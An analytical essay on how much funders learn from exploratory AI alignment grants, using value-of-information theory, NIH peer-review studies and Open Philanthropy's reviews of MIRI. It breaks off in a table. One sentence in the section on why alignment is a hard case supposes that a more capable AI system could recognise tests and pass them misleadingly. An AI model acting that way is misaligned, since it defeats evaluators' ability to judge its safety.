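# What funders can learn from exploratory alignment research grants when results are slow and hard to judge

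## How a grant can inform later funding, and how delay and doubt reduce that value

AI alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems act as the people who build and use them intend. Philanthropic foundations, government agencies and AI companies pay for it. Some of the money goes to established programmes and some to speculative projects, such as those that use an untried method or are led by a researcher with no track record. Many speculative projects produce little, but funders often defend the spending by saying that even the failures teach them where to put later money.

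That defence appeals to the value of what a funder can learn from a grant. An *exploratory grant* is one made partly to find out whether a person, method or research direction deserves more money. Its *direct value* is the good it does through its results, whether or not the funder notices. Its *value of information* is the expected gain from being able to make later decisions differently because of what the grant revealed. The later choice to expand, continue or stop funding is the *follow-up decision*.

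A grant can have direct value without informing later funding, or the reverse. If six months of salary produce a software tool that several laboratories adopt without telling anyone, the direct value is high but the funder has learned nothing. If the six months produce nothing usable but lead the funder to drop a $5 million plan, the whole benefit is informational, and its size depends on what that plan would have achieved.

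### Information has to be able to change a decision

Decision analysts can calculate what information is worth using a method Ronald Howard set out in *Information Value Theory* (1966). In his example, a construction company is about to bid for a government contract that will go to the lowest bidder, and a spy offers to reveal the lowest competing bid. The company first calculates its expected profit from the best bid it can choose without the spy's information. It then calculates its expected profit if it hears the spy first and chooses the best bid for each possible report. The difference is the most it should pay the spy.

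If every possible report would lead to the same bid, the two profits are equal and the spy's services are worth nothing. De Lara and Gossner (2019), in *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information*, proved more generally that information has positive value exactly when there is some chance that a choice that looks best now will stop being best. So a funder can be surprised by a grant's results and learn a lot from them, yet gain nothing in Howard's sense, if it would have made the same follow-up decision anyway.

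*Research to Help Projects Operate Successfully* (2023), a paper on research for aid projects, offers a practical form of the test. Before anyone collects data, research planners ask managers what they would change depending on the results. Sometimes the managers would change nothing, because they have already committed to part of the programme for political reasons. Results would also change nothing for a grantmaker who intends to renew a grantee regardless, or who has no budget for a follow-up.

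### A worked example

Suppose a funder thinks a research direction has a 10% chance of being good. Follow-up funding would cost $5 million and produce $30 million worth of benefit if the direction is good, and nothing otherwise. Follow-up funding is therefore worth its cost only if the probability of success is above 5/30, or 16.7%, which is the *funding threshold*. At 10%, the expected benefit is only $3 million, so without further evidence the funder declines.

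If a grant could settle the question for certain, there would be a one-in-ten chance that the funder would learn the direction is good and gain $25 million after costs. Otherwise it would decline, as it was going to do anyway. Perfect information is therefore worth $2.5 million, which is the most that the information from any real grant could be worth for this one decision.

In practice, funders get a *signal*, meaning anything they observe that bears on whether the work is succeeding, such as a review, a paper or a test result. Its quality depends on how often it looks good when the work is good (the *true-positive rate*) and how often it looks good when the work is not (the *false-positive rate*). Suppose a signal has rates of 80% and 10%, or 80/10 for short, and 100 of 1,000 directions like this one are good. Then 80 of the good directions get a good signal, and so do 90 of the other 900.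 If the funder follows up on all 170, it spends $850 million and gets back $2,400 million, for a net gain of $1,550 million, or $1.55 million per direction.

The same arithmetic applies to any signal. If its true-positive rate is t and its false-positive rate is f, acting on good signals gains (2.5t − 4.5f) million dollars. If this is negative, the funder does better to ignore the signal, so its value is zero.

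| Signal (true-positive / false-positive rate) | Probability after a good signal | Probability after a bad signal | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect (100/0) | 100% | 0% | $2.5M |
| 80/10 | 47% | 2.4% | $1.55M |
| 60/30 | 18% | 6.0% | $0.15M |
| 60/35 | 16% | 6.4% | $0 |

A good result from the 60/35 signal is real evidence, raising the probability from 10% to 16%. But 16% is still below the threshold, so the funder declines whatever the result, and the signal has no value for the funding decision. It would have a little value if its false-positive rate were five percentage points lower. False positives matter so much because bad directions outnumber good ones nine to one. An extra percentage point on the false-positive rate costs the funder $45,000, while an extra point on the true-positive rate gains it only $25,000.

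There is an awkward implication for the claim that even failures teach. In this example the failures contribute nothing. The funder was going to decline, a bad signal leaves it declining, and all of the $1.55 million comes from the cases where the signal looked good. A failure has value as information about a direction only if the funder would otherwise have gone on paying for it. Even then the failure must be convincing enough. A funder who starts at 30% will follow up by default, and a bad 60/35 signal lowers the probability only to 21%, which is still above the threshold, so the money goes out just the same. (A failure might still inform decisions about *other* directions or people, but then those are the decisions a funder should be able to point to.)

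The threshold also falls as the value of success rises. A funder who expects heavy-tailed returns, where a few successes supply most of the total value, may value success at far more than $30 million and so be willing to act on a much lower probability.

### Noisier signals are never worth more

The statistician David Blackwell worked out when one source of evidence is better than another for everyone, whatever they have to decide. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, adopted a definition in which one experiment is more informative than another if, in every decision problem, it lets the decision maker achieve any result the other would allow. He showed that this holds whenever adding random noise to the better experiment's results could generate the poorer one's. He also proved the converse for problems with two possible states of the world, such as "good direction" and "not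 good". Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, extended the equivalence to experiments with infinitely many outcomes. In economics textbooks, such as QuantEcon's *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments*, the result is that every decision maker who updates beliefs by the rules of probability does at least as well with the less noisy signal.

The imperfect signals in the table form a chain of this kind. If a careless clerk handles the 80/10 reviews and relabels 31% of the good verdicts as bad and 26% of the bad verdicts as good, the funder receives a 60/30 signal. If a second clerk then flips about 7% of the good verdicts and 10% of the bad ones, the signal becomes 60/35. Blackwell gives a simple check for signals with two outcomes, which is that the more informative one spreads the resulting probabilities further apart in both directions. In the table, the spread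 shrinks from 2.4%–47% to 6.0%–18% and then to 6.4%–16%.

Many pairs of signals can't be ranked this way. Suppose a strict reviewer approves 40% of good directions and 2% of bad ones, while a lenient reviewer approves 95% of good directions and 50% of bad ones. For the funder who starts at a 10% probability that a direction is good, the strict reviewer is worth $0.91 million and the lenient one about $0.13 million. A funder who starts at 50% would follow up by default. The strict reviewer is worth nothing to this funder, because a rejection leaves the probability at 38%, which is still high enough to follow up. The lenient reviewer is worth about $0.63 million, because a rejection lowers the probability much further. Whether a grant produced "good evidence" therefore depends on which way the funder was already leaning.

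### When a little information is worth nothing

The worthless 60/35 signal is related to a well-known result in economics. *A nonconcavity in the value of information* (Radner and Stiglitz, 1984) gave conditions under which a small amount of information has zero marginal value. *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information* (Chade and Schlee, 2001) restates the theorem, which covers problems with finitely many states of the world and finitely many possible signals, where a single number stands for the quantity of information and zero means none. The probability of each signal in each state must be differentiable at zero, which roughly means that the signal does not become informative too quickly as the quantity rises from zero. The decision maker must also have a best policy that ignores the signal when the quantity is zero and changes continuously as the quantity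 rises from there.

Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, explains the intuition in terms of ranges of belief. Each action is best over some range, and if the starting belief lies well inside one of those ranges, evidence that barely moves it cannot change the action. For a funder with a yes-or-no choice, declining is best at any belief below 16.7%, so a weak enough signal won't change the decision of a funder who starts at 10%. In this example, the value is exactly zero over a whole range of weak signals, which is a stronger result than the theorem requires.

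If the first bit of information is worth nothing and a larger amount is worth something, information must have increasing returns somewhere in between. One consequence Chade and Schlee list is that people will not buy information in small quantities. For example, one 60/35 review is worth nothing to the funder, but two are worth $0.35 million if the reviewers err independently, because two good verdicts raise the probability to about 25%. A funder who buys one cheap review for each of many directions may therefore learn a little about each, but not enough to act on any of them.

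The theorem has exceptions. If two actions tie at the starting belief, even a tiny change in belief decides between them. The same 60/35 signal would be worth $1.04 million to a funder who starts exactly at the 16.7% threshold. De Lara and Gossner illustrate the general pattern with a person deciding whether to buy insurance. While she is confident that she should not buy, a little information about her risk has no value. When she is undecided, the value grows in proportion to how far the information moves her belief. Once she is buying and only has to choose how much cover, the value grows with the square of that movement. A funder who can adjust the size of a grant smoothly is like someone choosing how much cover to buy, and gets a small positive value even from weak evidence.

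The value of a little information also depends on how its quantity is measured. In *A tight sufficient condition for Radner-Stiglitz nonconcavity in the value of information*, De Lara and Gilotte (2007) show that if the expected shift in belief shrinks faster than the quantity of information does, the marginal value of information, starting from none, is zero for every decision maker, whatever their preferences. Whitmeyer shows that this marginal value is always positive if one measures quantity by the expected reduction in uncertainty and lets the decision maker choose the most useful signal of a given size.

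Suppose the funder has a test that a bad direction never passes and a good one passes only 5% of the time. By Shannon entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty, this test provides almost exactly as much information as the 60/35 review, about 0.017 bits. But the test is worth $125,000 and the review is worth nothing, because when a direction passes the test, the funder knows what to do. De Lara and Gossner find a similar contrast for evidence that accumulates over time. For a confident decision maker, briefly watching a noisy trend has no marginal value, but briefly waiting for a rare breakthrough does if a single breakthrough would be enough to change the choice. An exploratory grant with a small chance of a decisive result can therefore be a better purchase than one that is sure to leave a vague good impression.

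### What delay does to the figures

So far every signal has arrived immediately. Suppose instead that a signal takes five years to arrive, and that each year there is a 20% chance that the follow-up decision stops mattering, for example because the researcher has left the field, another funder has stepped in, or AI systems have changed so much that the method no longer applies. The chance that the decision still matters after five years is 0.8^5, or 33%. The value of the 80/10 signal therefore falls from $1.55 million to $0.51 million, and the value of the 60/30 signal from $0.15 million to $0.05 million.

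By those figures, an exploratory grant of $0.3 million with an 80/10 signal is worth five times its cost as information alone if the signal is immediate. The information is still worth comfortably more than the grant costs after a five-year wait, but not after a little more than seven years. With a 60/30 signal, the information is worth only half the cost even if it is immediate, so the grant's direct value has to cover the rest. After a five-year wait, direct value has to cover $0.25 million of the $0.3 million. With a 60/35 signal, the information is worth nothing to the funder, so direct value has to justify the whole grant.

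Perfect knowledge that arrives in five years is worth $0.82 million, about half as much as a fallible 80/10 verdict today. The funder should prefer that verdict to perfect knowledge that takes much more than two years to arrive.

Hagiwara, Paoli and colleagues (2022), in *A value of information framework for assessing the trade-offs associated with uncertainty*, studied this trade-off for chemical safety tests. They call the value of a late result the "expected value of delayed sample information", and define the cost of delay as how much more the same result would be worth immediately. In one hypothetical case, they compared a $5,000 test that takes a year with a more precise $5 million test that takes five. If both gave results immediately, the slower test would be worth $36.7 billion to a regulator and the faster one $31.4 billion. With the delays included, the slower test is worth $23.1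 billion and the faster one $28.9 billion. But when they assumed the regulator knew more at the outset, the slower test was worth more even with the delay. In another case, cutting the uncertainty by 70% after five years was worth about as much as cutting it by 40% almost immediately.

A late answer is also useful for less time. In an example from *Putting the substance in substantial evidence*, a paper on drug regulation, a study that takes two years to report leaves ten years in which patients benefit from the better decision. The study gains them about 435 years of good health in total, but they lose 127 because of the wait.

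Waiting can do net harm if the funder would otherwise have acted. For the funder who starts at 30%, following up today has an expected net value of $4 million. Holding the money back for five years to get an 80/10 signal would lead to a better decision, worth $5.65 million if it were certain to still matter, but the 33% chance that it will reduces its value to $1.85 million. Hagiwara and colleagues found the same effect for a regulator who weighs health benefits against the cost of controls. In one scenario, waiting for the five-year test raised the total cost to society by about $2.3 billion because people continued to be exposed in the meantime. For a funder already above its threshold, an exploratory grant makes more sense alongside the main funding than before it.

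Funders can shorten the wait with a good *proxy*, an early, observable measure that stands in for the outcome they care about. But in simulations, Mann, Gowal and colleagues (2019) found that relying on an uninformative proxy usually gave worse predictions than using none (*Learning from Delayed Outcomes via Proxies with Applications to Recommender Systems*).

### Why alignment research is a hard case

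The example optimistically assumes that the funder will eventually get a signal and will know how reliable it is. Both assumptions are less safe in alignment research.

Much alignment research concerns AI systems more capable than today's, but researchers have to test their methods on the models they have. A method may work well on those models and then fail on a more capable system, for instance because that system can recognise the test. The early success would then be a false positive, and nobody can count such cases until the later systems exist.

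Even then, the funder may still not learn the outcome. Howard's construction company soon finds out whether it won the contract. But if an alignment method helps to prevent a disaster, the funder sees only that no disaster happened, which it would also see if the method were useless and the danger had never been real. Waiting longer does not help the funder tell these cases apart, which makes this a deeper problem than delay.

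Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, had a related difficulty when he looked for evidence on how accurate forecasts of ten years or more tend to be. He was writing for Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker renamed Coefficient Giving in late 2025. The ideal study would test forecasting methods on many such questions, but it would take at least ten years to produce results. Old forecasts were little help because so many were too vague to score. One from 1964 predicted "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, and Muehlhauser points out that nobody can say which machines would count. Others were precise enough, but reliable figures to check them against were hard to find. A grant proposal that promises "progress on understanding deceptive AI" is also too vague to judge, even after the grant ends.

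Because outcomes are so scarce, funders rely on expert opinion, but few people can judge technical alignment work. Many of them know one another, have read the same papers and depend on the same small group of funders, so their errors are unlikely to be independent. By the sums above, a single 60/35 review is worth nothing. Two independent ones are worth $0.35 million together, but if the second reviewer always agrees with the first, the pair is also worth nothing.

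The funder therefore has to guess its own true-positive and false-positive rates, and the value of a signal is very sensitive to them. With a true-positive rate of 60%, the signal loses all its value once the false-positive rate passes one third. Telling 30% from 35% would take a long record of reviews with known outcomes, which alignment research doesn't have. A wrong guess can also do more harm than wasting the grant. A funder who believes its rates are 80% and 10%, when they are really 60% and 35%, will follow up on every good verdict and lose an average of $75,000 per direction, while ignoring the signal would have cost it nothing. In most fields, disappointing results would eventually expose the mistake, but in alignment research the funder could keep making it for years.

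## Biomedical grants: how well expert scores predict results in large samples

Biomedicine has a long record of grant reviews and outcomes, which alignment research lacks. For decades, expert panels have scored applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest public funder of medical research. In *Taking Stock*, Sampat calls biomedicine perhaps the best field for studying science funding, because economists can trace grants to publications and patents, and patents to approved drugs.

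### Better scores go with better results, on average

In *Big names or big ideas* (2015), Danielle Li and Leila Agha studied 137,215 R01s, the NIH's main research project grants, funded between 1980 and 2008. Each application had a percentile from 0 (best) to 100 (worst), and the NIH mostly funded applications in that order until the money ran out. The average funded grant had a percentile of 14. Li and Agha counted the publications that acknowledged each grant within five years, the citations those publications had received by 2013, and the patents that cited the grant or its publications.

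Grants with percentile scores about 10 points worse had 15% fewer publications and 19% fewer citations. Reviewers could produce that pattern by favouring famous applicants, whose papers attract citations anyway. So Li and Agha compared grants that the same panel had reviewed in the same year, and controlled for the applicant's earlier publications, citations, grants, training, experience and institution. A 10-point worse score still went with 7% fewer publications and 15% fewer citations, so the reviewers had seen something that was not in the applicants' CVs. Lars Lefgren, an economist commenting in Science News' *A peer-reviewed study finds value in peer-reviewed research*, concluded that reviewers "do on average have a clue".

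The scores were best at predicting exceptional work, which is what a funder cares about if it expects a few grants to produce most of the value. A score ten points worse predicted 22% fewer papers among the 0.1% most cited and 16% fewer in the top 5%. Most of the drop in top-0.1% papers occurred among the very best scores. A grant near percentile 0 produced about 0.05 more of these papers than one near percentile 10, enough to double the average grant's count, but the difference between percentiles 20 and 30 was only 0.0004. Li and Agha found no sign that reviewers could screen out work that hardly anyone would cite.

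### Why close contenders still look alike

A funder's hard choices are between fairly good applications near the cut-off. Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed the same data for that range. They kept the 102,740 grants with percentiles of 20 or better, because NIH cut-offs had seldom been looser. Each one-point worsening in percentile was associated with 9.6 fewer citations, but percentiles explained only about 1% of the variation between grants. Of the 1,987 grants with a percentile of 0, 17% produced no citations.

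Given one random grant from the more-cited half of this sample and one from the less-cited half, the percentile would identify the more-cited grant 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A cut-off in the middle of the percentile range would pass roughly 53% of grants in the more-cited half and 47% of those in the less-cited half. If a funder initially gave a grant a 50% chance of being in the more-cited half, a good score would raise that to 53% and a bad one would lower it to 47%. The score could therefore change a follow-up decision only if the funder's threshold for funding lay between those two figures.

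Both papers can be right because citations vary so much from grant to grant. The figures from Fang and colleagues imply that citations per grant had a standard deviation of about 600, while grants at percentile 15 averaged 96 fewer citations than grants at percentile 5. Over a thousand grants, that is 96,000 citations, a real loss for an agency the size of the NIH. But between any two grants, a difference of 96 is too small to distinguish from ordinary variation. To have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, a funder would need more than 600 grants at each of the two percentiles. An alignment funder with a few dozen grants could therefore have reviewers as good as the NIH's and be unable to show it.

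Two earlier studies that Fang and colleagues cite, one of over 400 grants and one of 1,492, found no correlation between scores and productivity. A study of 400 grants would probably miss a correlation this weak, though a study of 1,492 should usually detect it.

Fang and colleagues could not adjust citations for the year of the award. Citations per paper roughly doubled between 1980 and 2004, and later grants tended to have better percentiles because competition was tighter, so part of even this weak correlation may have nothing to do with reviewers' judgment. However, the 2025 review *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* seems to go too far in describing the range from 2% to 20% as having essentially no signal. Fang and colleagues found that grants beyond the top few percentiles did not differ significantly from their neighbours, but a shallow, steady decline would give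 the same result.

Reviewer disagreement is one likely cause of the weak prediction. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, analysed 134,991 reviews of 28,573 applications to four Norwegian funders. Only 3% of the variation in disagreement came from some reviewers being consistently further from their colleagues than others. Most of the variation was specific to the application or unexplained, so replacing the few reviewers who differ most from their colleagues would not help much. Reviewers the funders had picked for their subject expertise disagreed slightly more than general panel members.

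Adding reviewers can make scores more reliable. In earlier studies that Hesselberg and colleagues cite, differences between applications accounted for only 17% to 37% of the variation in individual reviewers' scores. A funder would need to average the scores of between 6 and 15 reviewers per application to raise that share to 75%, the usual standard for good reliability. The average would then be stable, but it could still be wrong about which applications are best.

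### The missing results of rejected applications

Li and Agha looked only at funded grants, and so did Fang and colleagues. This makes sense because money itself helps people publish, so a comparison with rejected applicants would mix up the reviewers' foresight with the effect of the grant. But without data on rejected applications, we don't know how much good work the panels turned away, so we can't calculate their true-positive rate.

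Li and Agha thought it unlikely that the NIH systematically rejects high-potential applications, because funded grants with better scores produced more top papers. This assumes that the same trend holds among rejected applications, which it may not. About 1% of the funded grants in their data had percentiles worse than 50, usually because NIH staff had overruled the ranking, and within this group, grants with worse scores received more citations. Li and Agha attribute this to the staff choosing their exceptions well. If so, the panels had scored at least some applications too harshly.

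Clancy's *What if the NIH had been 40% smaller?* describes a 2025 study that he wrote with Li and two others. They identified the lowest-priority 40% of grants that the NIH funded from 1980 to 2007, then looked for links to drugs approved this century. According to MIT News' *How federal research support has helped create life-changing medicines*, 40 of 557 drugs had patents with direct links to NIH-funded work, and 14 of those 40 had links to the low-priority grants. That is 35%, close to what one would expect if priority were unrelated to which grants lead to drugs, although the numbers are small and one drug can draw on several grants.

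Indirect links were much more common. Just over half of the 557 drugs had a patent citing at least one publication from a low-priority grant. A single citation may mean very little, though, and the share fell to 12% when the researchers required at least a quarter of a patent's citations to come from such grants. Times Higher Education's *‘Alternative history’ shows half of drugs affected by smaller NIH* reports that the drugs with links to low-priority grants were no less valuable than the others. These findings make the line look rather arbitrary, although they don't show what became of the applications below it.

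In August 2026, the NIH proposed withholding final scores and percentiles, even from its own programme staff, and reporting only whether an application fell in the top quarter, the second quarter or below (*Request for Information (RFI) on Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes*, 2026). One of its reasons was the scores' "imperfect discriminative ability". The Society for Neuroscience (2026) objected that scores may still distinguish the top of a group from the bottom even if they cannot distinguish between applications with similar scores.

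Blackwell's theorem partly supports the objectors, because a band is a less precise version of the score and can't be more useful to someone who weighs the score correctly. The NIH therefore has to argue that its staff give the scores too much weight. Marcum (2026), in *My Response to Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes from NIH Peer Review*, wants the agency instead to publish full scores for every application, including those it did not fund. That would supply half of the missing data, but someone would still have to find out what the rejected applicants did next.

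### Longer funding brought more hit papers and more flops

A funder can also rely less on scoring proposals and give promising people more time. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011), in *Incentives and Creativity*, compared NIH-funded scientists with investigators at the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a non-profit organisation that tolerates early failure. NIH grants typically ran for three to five years and paid for a specific project. Hughes usually appointed people for five years, let them change direction, and kept paying for two more years if it dropped them. Its first review was lenient. About 15% of investigators lost their appointments, and how much they had published made no detectable difference to who stayed. At the second review, 28% of the remaining investigators lost theirs, and how much they had published did affect who stayed.

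Hughes chooses scientists who are already outstanding, so the comparison group has to be strong too. Azoulay and colleagues started with 73 Hughes investigators appointed between 1993 and 1995 and 393 winners of prestigious early-career prizes in the same fields. They dropped people with no good match, which left 69 investigators and 348 prize winners. They then weighted the prize winners to resemble the Hughes group in earlier top papers, funding and background, and compared how each group's output changed over time.

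By this method, a Hughes appointment raised the number of papers by 39%, papers among the top 5% by citations by 55%, and papers in the top 1% by 97%. Azoulay and colleagues also compared scientists' papers with their own earlier work. Hughes investigators published 35% to 43% more papers that beat their previous best, and 31% to 37% more flops, meaning papers that fell below their previous worst. The extra flops suggest that the investigators were taking bigger risks, since there would be little reason to expect them if Hughes had only picked rising stars. But the evidence on flops is weaker than the evidence on hit papers, because scientists in both groups averaged about 3.5 flops before adjustment.

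The two groups' output was similar for the first three years after appointment, and the Hughes group pulled ahead only after four or five. A funder who compared them at year three would have concluded that the generous terms made no difference. Because Hughes kept its first review lenient, it made little use of early information about who was struggling, but it had better evidence when it made its tougher decisions later.

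Hughes investigators who applied for NIH grants between 2003 and 2008 scored worse than the prize winners, averaging 178 against 162 on a scale where 100 is best and 500 is worst. Perhaps they put less effort into proposals they did not need, but panels may also mark down risky work. Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023) note in *Choose Your Moments* that novel ideas are less likely to get consistently high ratings, which hurts them when a funder averages the scores.

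Azoulay and colleagues describe an application that Mario Capecchi sent the NIH in 1980, proposing three projects. The reviewers liked two of them and unanimously opposed the third, which was to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells. The NIH gave him the grant and advised him to drop that project. He put almost all his effort into it, had strong evidence within four years, and shared a Nobel Prize for the work in 2007. If he had proposed only that project, it would probably have been one of the rejected applications whose results nobody can see.

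The Hughes study does not isolate the effect of patience, because the appointments were not random and came with a lot of money. Per dollar, Hughes investigators published no more papers than NIH-funded scientists. The blog Nintil calls the effect "perhaps too good to be true" and says the model probably could not spread far beyond a narrow elite.

### How the date of evaluation can reverse a verdict

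Novel work can look worse than ordinary work at first and better later. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017), in *Bias against Novelty in Science*, followed 661,643 research articles from 2001 for up to 15 years. They called a paper novel if its references paired journals that no earlier paper since 1980 had cited together, and scored it higher if those journals had little in common. Most papers (89%) made no new pairing. They called papers in the top 1% of their field on this score "highly novel" and the other novel papers "moderately novel".

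The table gives the odds that a novel paper was among the 1% most cited in its field, compared with a similar paper that was not novel. Wang and colleagues adjusted for field, number of authors, number of references and international collaboration.

| Years of citations counted | Highly novel | Moderately novel |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −27% | −24% |
| 2 | −25% | −19% |
| 3 | −3% (not significant) | −10% |
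| 4 | +15% | −7% |
| 5 | +17% | −4% (not significant) |
| 10 | +43% | +9% |
| 15 | +57% | +13% |

If 10 in every 1,000 ordinary papers reach the top 1%, then about 8 in 1,000 highly novel papers do so when citations are counted over two years, and about 16 when they are counted over fifteen. A funder using this measure to choose between a novel programme and a conventional one would cut the novel one after two years but expand it after four. Moderately novel papers had no significant advantage until the ninth year.

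The better verdict loses value while the funder waits for it. If a paper appears three years into a grant and the funder needs four years of citations, the verdict comes in year seven. In the earlier example, where the follow-up decision has a 20% chance each year of no longer mattering, only 21% of the information's value would be left by then.

But slow recognition does not explain every unnoticed project. Even after 15 years, about 984 of those 1,000 highly novel papers had not reached the top 1%, and highly novel papers had 15% higher odds of ending up among the least-cited tenth. A lack of early recognition is weak evidence against a novel project and does not count in its favour.

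The papers' late success came from outside their own fields. Highly novel papers had 95% higher odds of being among the most cited by other fields, but no significant advantage in their own. A panel drawn entirely from a project's own field may therefore miss its value.

Wang and colleagues counted a new pairing only if another paper reused it within three years. This brings in some hindsight, but the results held when they relaxed the rule. Several findings did not hold in the social sciences and humanities, and the study leaves out projects that failed before producing a paper.

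### What carries over to alignment research

Citations are a proxy for a paper's usefulness. They measure how much other researchers use a paper, and researchers may cite one because it is convenient to build on or because its authors are well known. If reviewers and later authors share tastes, scores will predict citations better than they predict usefulness.

Biomedicine can eventually correct some of these errors, because a drug has to work in trials and then in patients. According to MIT News, people with chronic myeloid leukaemia who respond to Gleevec, a drug approved in 2001, now survive at rates close to those of the general population. That result doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the research behind the drug. Alignment research has no comparable check, so the NIH figures can't be used to estimate how accurate alignment reviewers are. Their true-positive and false-positive rates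 could be better or worse.

The need for large samples applies to alignment grants, and a funder asking a handful of experts about a single alignment group has no such sample. The delay probably applies too, at least for work that combines ideas from distant fields.

An alignment funder has one advantage over the researchers who studied the NIH. It may receive few enough applications that it can check, some years later, what rejected applicants went on to do. The results of those who found money elsewhere would be especially informative, because they would show what the reviewers had missed and would not be limited by a lack of funding.

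## Grants to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute: expert opinion as the main evidence

When Open Philanthropy considered supporting the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2016, it had one applicant, a dozen reviewers and no agreed measure of success, whereas researchers who study the NIH can compare thousands of expert scores with thousands of citation counts.

MIRI is a nonprofit that began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. It spent years publicising the dangers of advanced AI before turning to full-time technical research in 2013. Its main research programme, agent foundations, tried to work out mathematically what good reasoning and decision-making consist of, in the hope that people could then build AI systems whose reasoning they understood. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI four general support grants between 2016 and 2020, totalling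 $14.6 million.

| Year | Sum | Period | Main stated basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $0.50M | 1 year | Mostly unfavourable reviews, outweighed in part by other considerations |
| 2017 | $3.75M | 3 years | One very positive review of a new result |
| 2019 | $2.65M | 2 years | Average of committee members' votes |
| 2020 | $7.70M | 2 years | Average of committee members' votes |

### The 2016 review

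Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for its most noteworthy results from the previous 18 months, and MIRI sent five. Four were about *logical uncertainty*, the problem of giving sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too much computation to check. The fifth was about how a computer system can reason reliably about computations like its own. At Open Philanthropy's request, MIRI favoured work by newer staff, because the funder wanted to know what an additional researcher would contribute.

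Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Chris Olah and Dario Amodei took part as technical advisers. Two of them read each of the four results that MIRI had written up. Open Philanthropy also recruited seven computer science professors and a graduate student as outside reviewers, though no paper had more than four reviewers. Only Christiano and Daniel Dewey, Open Philanthropy's programme officer for AI risk, reviewed the fifth result, on "logical induction", because MIRI had not yet written it up and wanted it kept confidential. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand how MIRI's agenda would make AI safer.

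Reviewers found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". The one clear exception was the paper on self-referential reasoning, whose outside reviewer thought few computer scientists could have done the work. Another paper, an unfinished draft, got very mixed reviews. After talking to its advisers, Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years.

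The advisers also generally did not think that solving the agenda's problems would be crucial for safety. They agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, led to transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy called its conclusion about the agenda's relevance particularly tentative, partly because some advisers thought versions of the research could be very valuable.

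Christiano had thought about these problems for longer than the other advisers and tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI's work. Open Philanthropy suggested that he might understand the alignment problem better than they did. But he had also collaborated with MIRI, and people who spend years on a problem usually thought it promising to begin with. His optimism could come from better understanding or from these other influences.

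Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more researchers, but gave $500,000 for one year. Some of its reasons for the grant had nothing to do with learning, such as recognising MIRI's early writing on alignment and compensating MIRI's staff for the time they had put into the review.

The grant was also partly exploratory. Open Philanthropy thought its assessment might be wrong, expected MIRI to have more chances to make its case, and said it would probably stop funding after two or three years if the case had not become stronger. To renew at that point, it would probably want a clearer argument for the agenda's relevance, impressive results from a newer programme on machine learning, or "new positive impact along some other dimension". The last condition was so vague that almost any success could meet it. Open Philanthropy was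 also likely to renew the grant after the first year whatever happened, because it thought its main questions would take longer to answer. First-year results could therefore easily lead to a bigger grant but were unlikely to end the funding.

### MIRI's reply, and the argument among donors

Before the reviews began, Open Philanthropy asked MIRI's executive director, Nate Soares, to predict them. *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (Soares, 2016) contains his predictions and a point-by-point reply to the reviews. He had put the chance that an outside reviewer would call the work "good" at 20%, 8%, 25% and 10% for the four written papers. MIRI also predicted that, whether or not it had made progress, reviewers would probably be unimpressed unless they had much longer discussions with its researchers.

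The predictions were roughly right about the general reception but less accurate about the details. The paper with the 10% forecast got the warmest review. Soares had also said he would be quite surprised if anyone called one of the other results incorrect, but an outside reviewer found gaps in its main proof. Soares conceded that the proof was "a bit lax", and a colleague posted clarifications.

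He accepted many of the other criticisms too. He agreed that the two most criticized papers weren't compelling individually, but said they mattered as a pair. One gave a method for assigning probabilities that respects logical relationships, so that if two claims can't both be true, their probabilities never add up to more than 1. The other gave a method that learns from patterns, so that after seeing enough digits of π, it should assign equal probability to a 5 and a 3 in some distant position. The simplest ways of doing these two things turned out to be incompatible, and attempts to combine them led to logical induction. MIRI (2016) concluded that the papers had been steps in the right direction, and that either it had explained them badly or their importance was hard to see from the papers alone.

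Eliezer Yudkowsky, a senior researcher at MIRI, made a broader argument before the reviews. He expected the most useful ideas in AI safety to be so simple that they would seem obvious to a reviewer who hadn't struggled with the problem, and he took difficult proofs as a sign that researchers were still confused. If he is right, technical difficulty is a poor measure of progress in this field. But his view also makes it hard to see how a disappointing review could count against MIRI.

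Some outside donors thought the assessment was unfair. One who gave to MIRI in late 2016 objected to the comparison with an unsupervised student. This donor thought the hard part was often stating a vague problem in mathematical terms, after which the solution might be easy. The donor also found it plausible that the papers matched the output of some of the best mathematics doctoral students at Oxford. One of Open Philanthropy's advisers replied that several reviewers had considered how MIRI formalized problems and had asked whether its definitions were the right ones, and the donor conceded part of the point.

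A critic on the other side thought MIRI had received about as fair a review as it could have hoped for, since Dewey and Christiano had both worked with it before. The critic thought weak research explained the reviews better than a failure to communicate did.

### How much should a poor review count?

MIRI's prediction implies that the reviews were weak evidence. Suppose a funder thinks there is a 30% chance that a group has made real progress. To use invented rates, say reviewers are unimpressed by 80% of groups that have made progress and 90% of groups that haven't. Out of 1,000 such groups, 240 of the 300 that have made progress would get a poor review, and so would 630 of the 700 that haven't. A poor review therefore lowers the probability of progress only from 30% to 28% (240/870).

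A favourable review is more informative. It goes to 60 of the groups that have made progress and 70 of the others, so it raises the probability of progress to 46%. Its true-positive rate is 20% and its false-positive rate is 10%.

With twelve reviewers, the result depends on what exactly the funder hears. The table assumes that they judge the same work and err independently.

| What the funder learns | Probability of progress |
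|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 30% |
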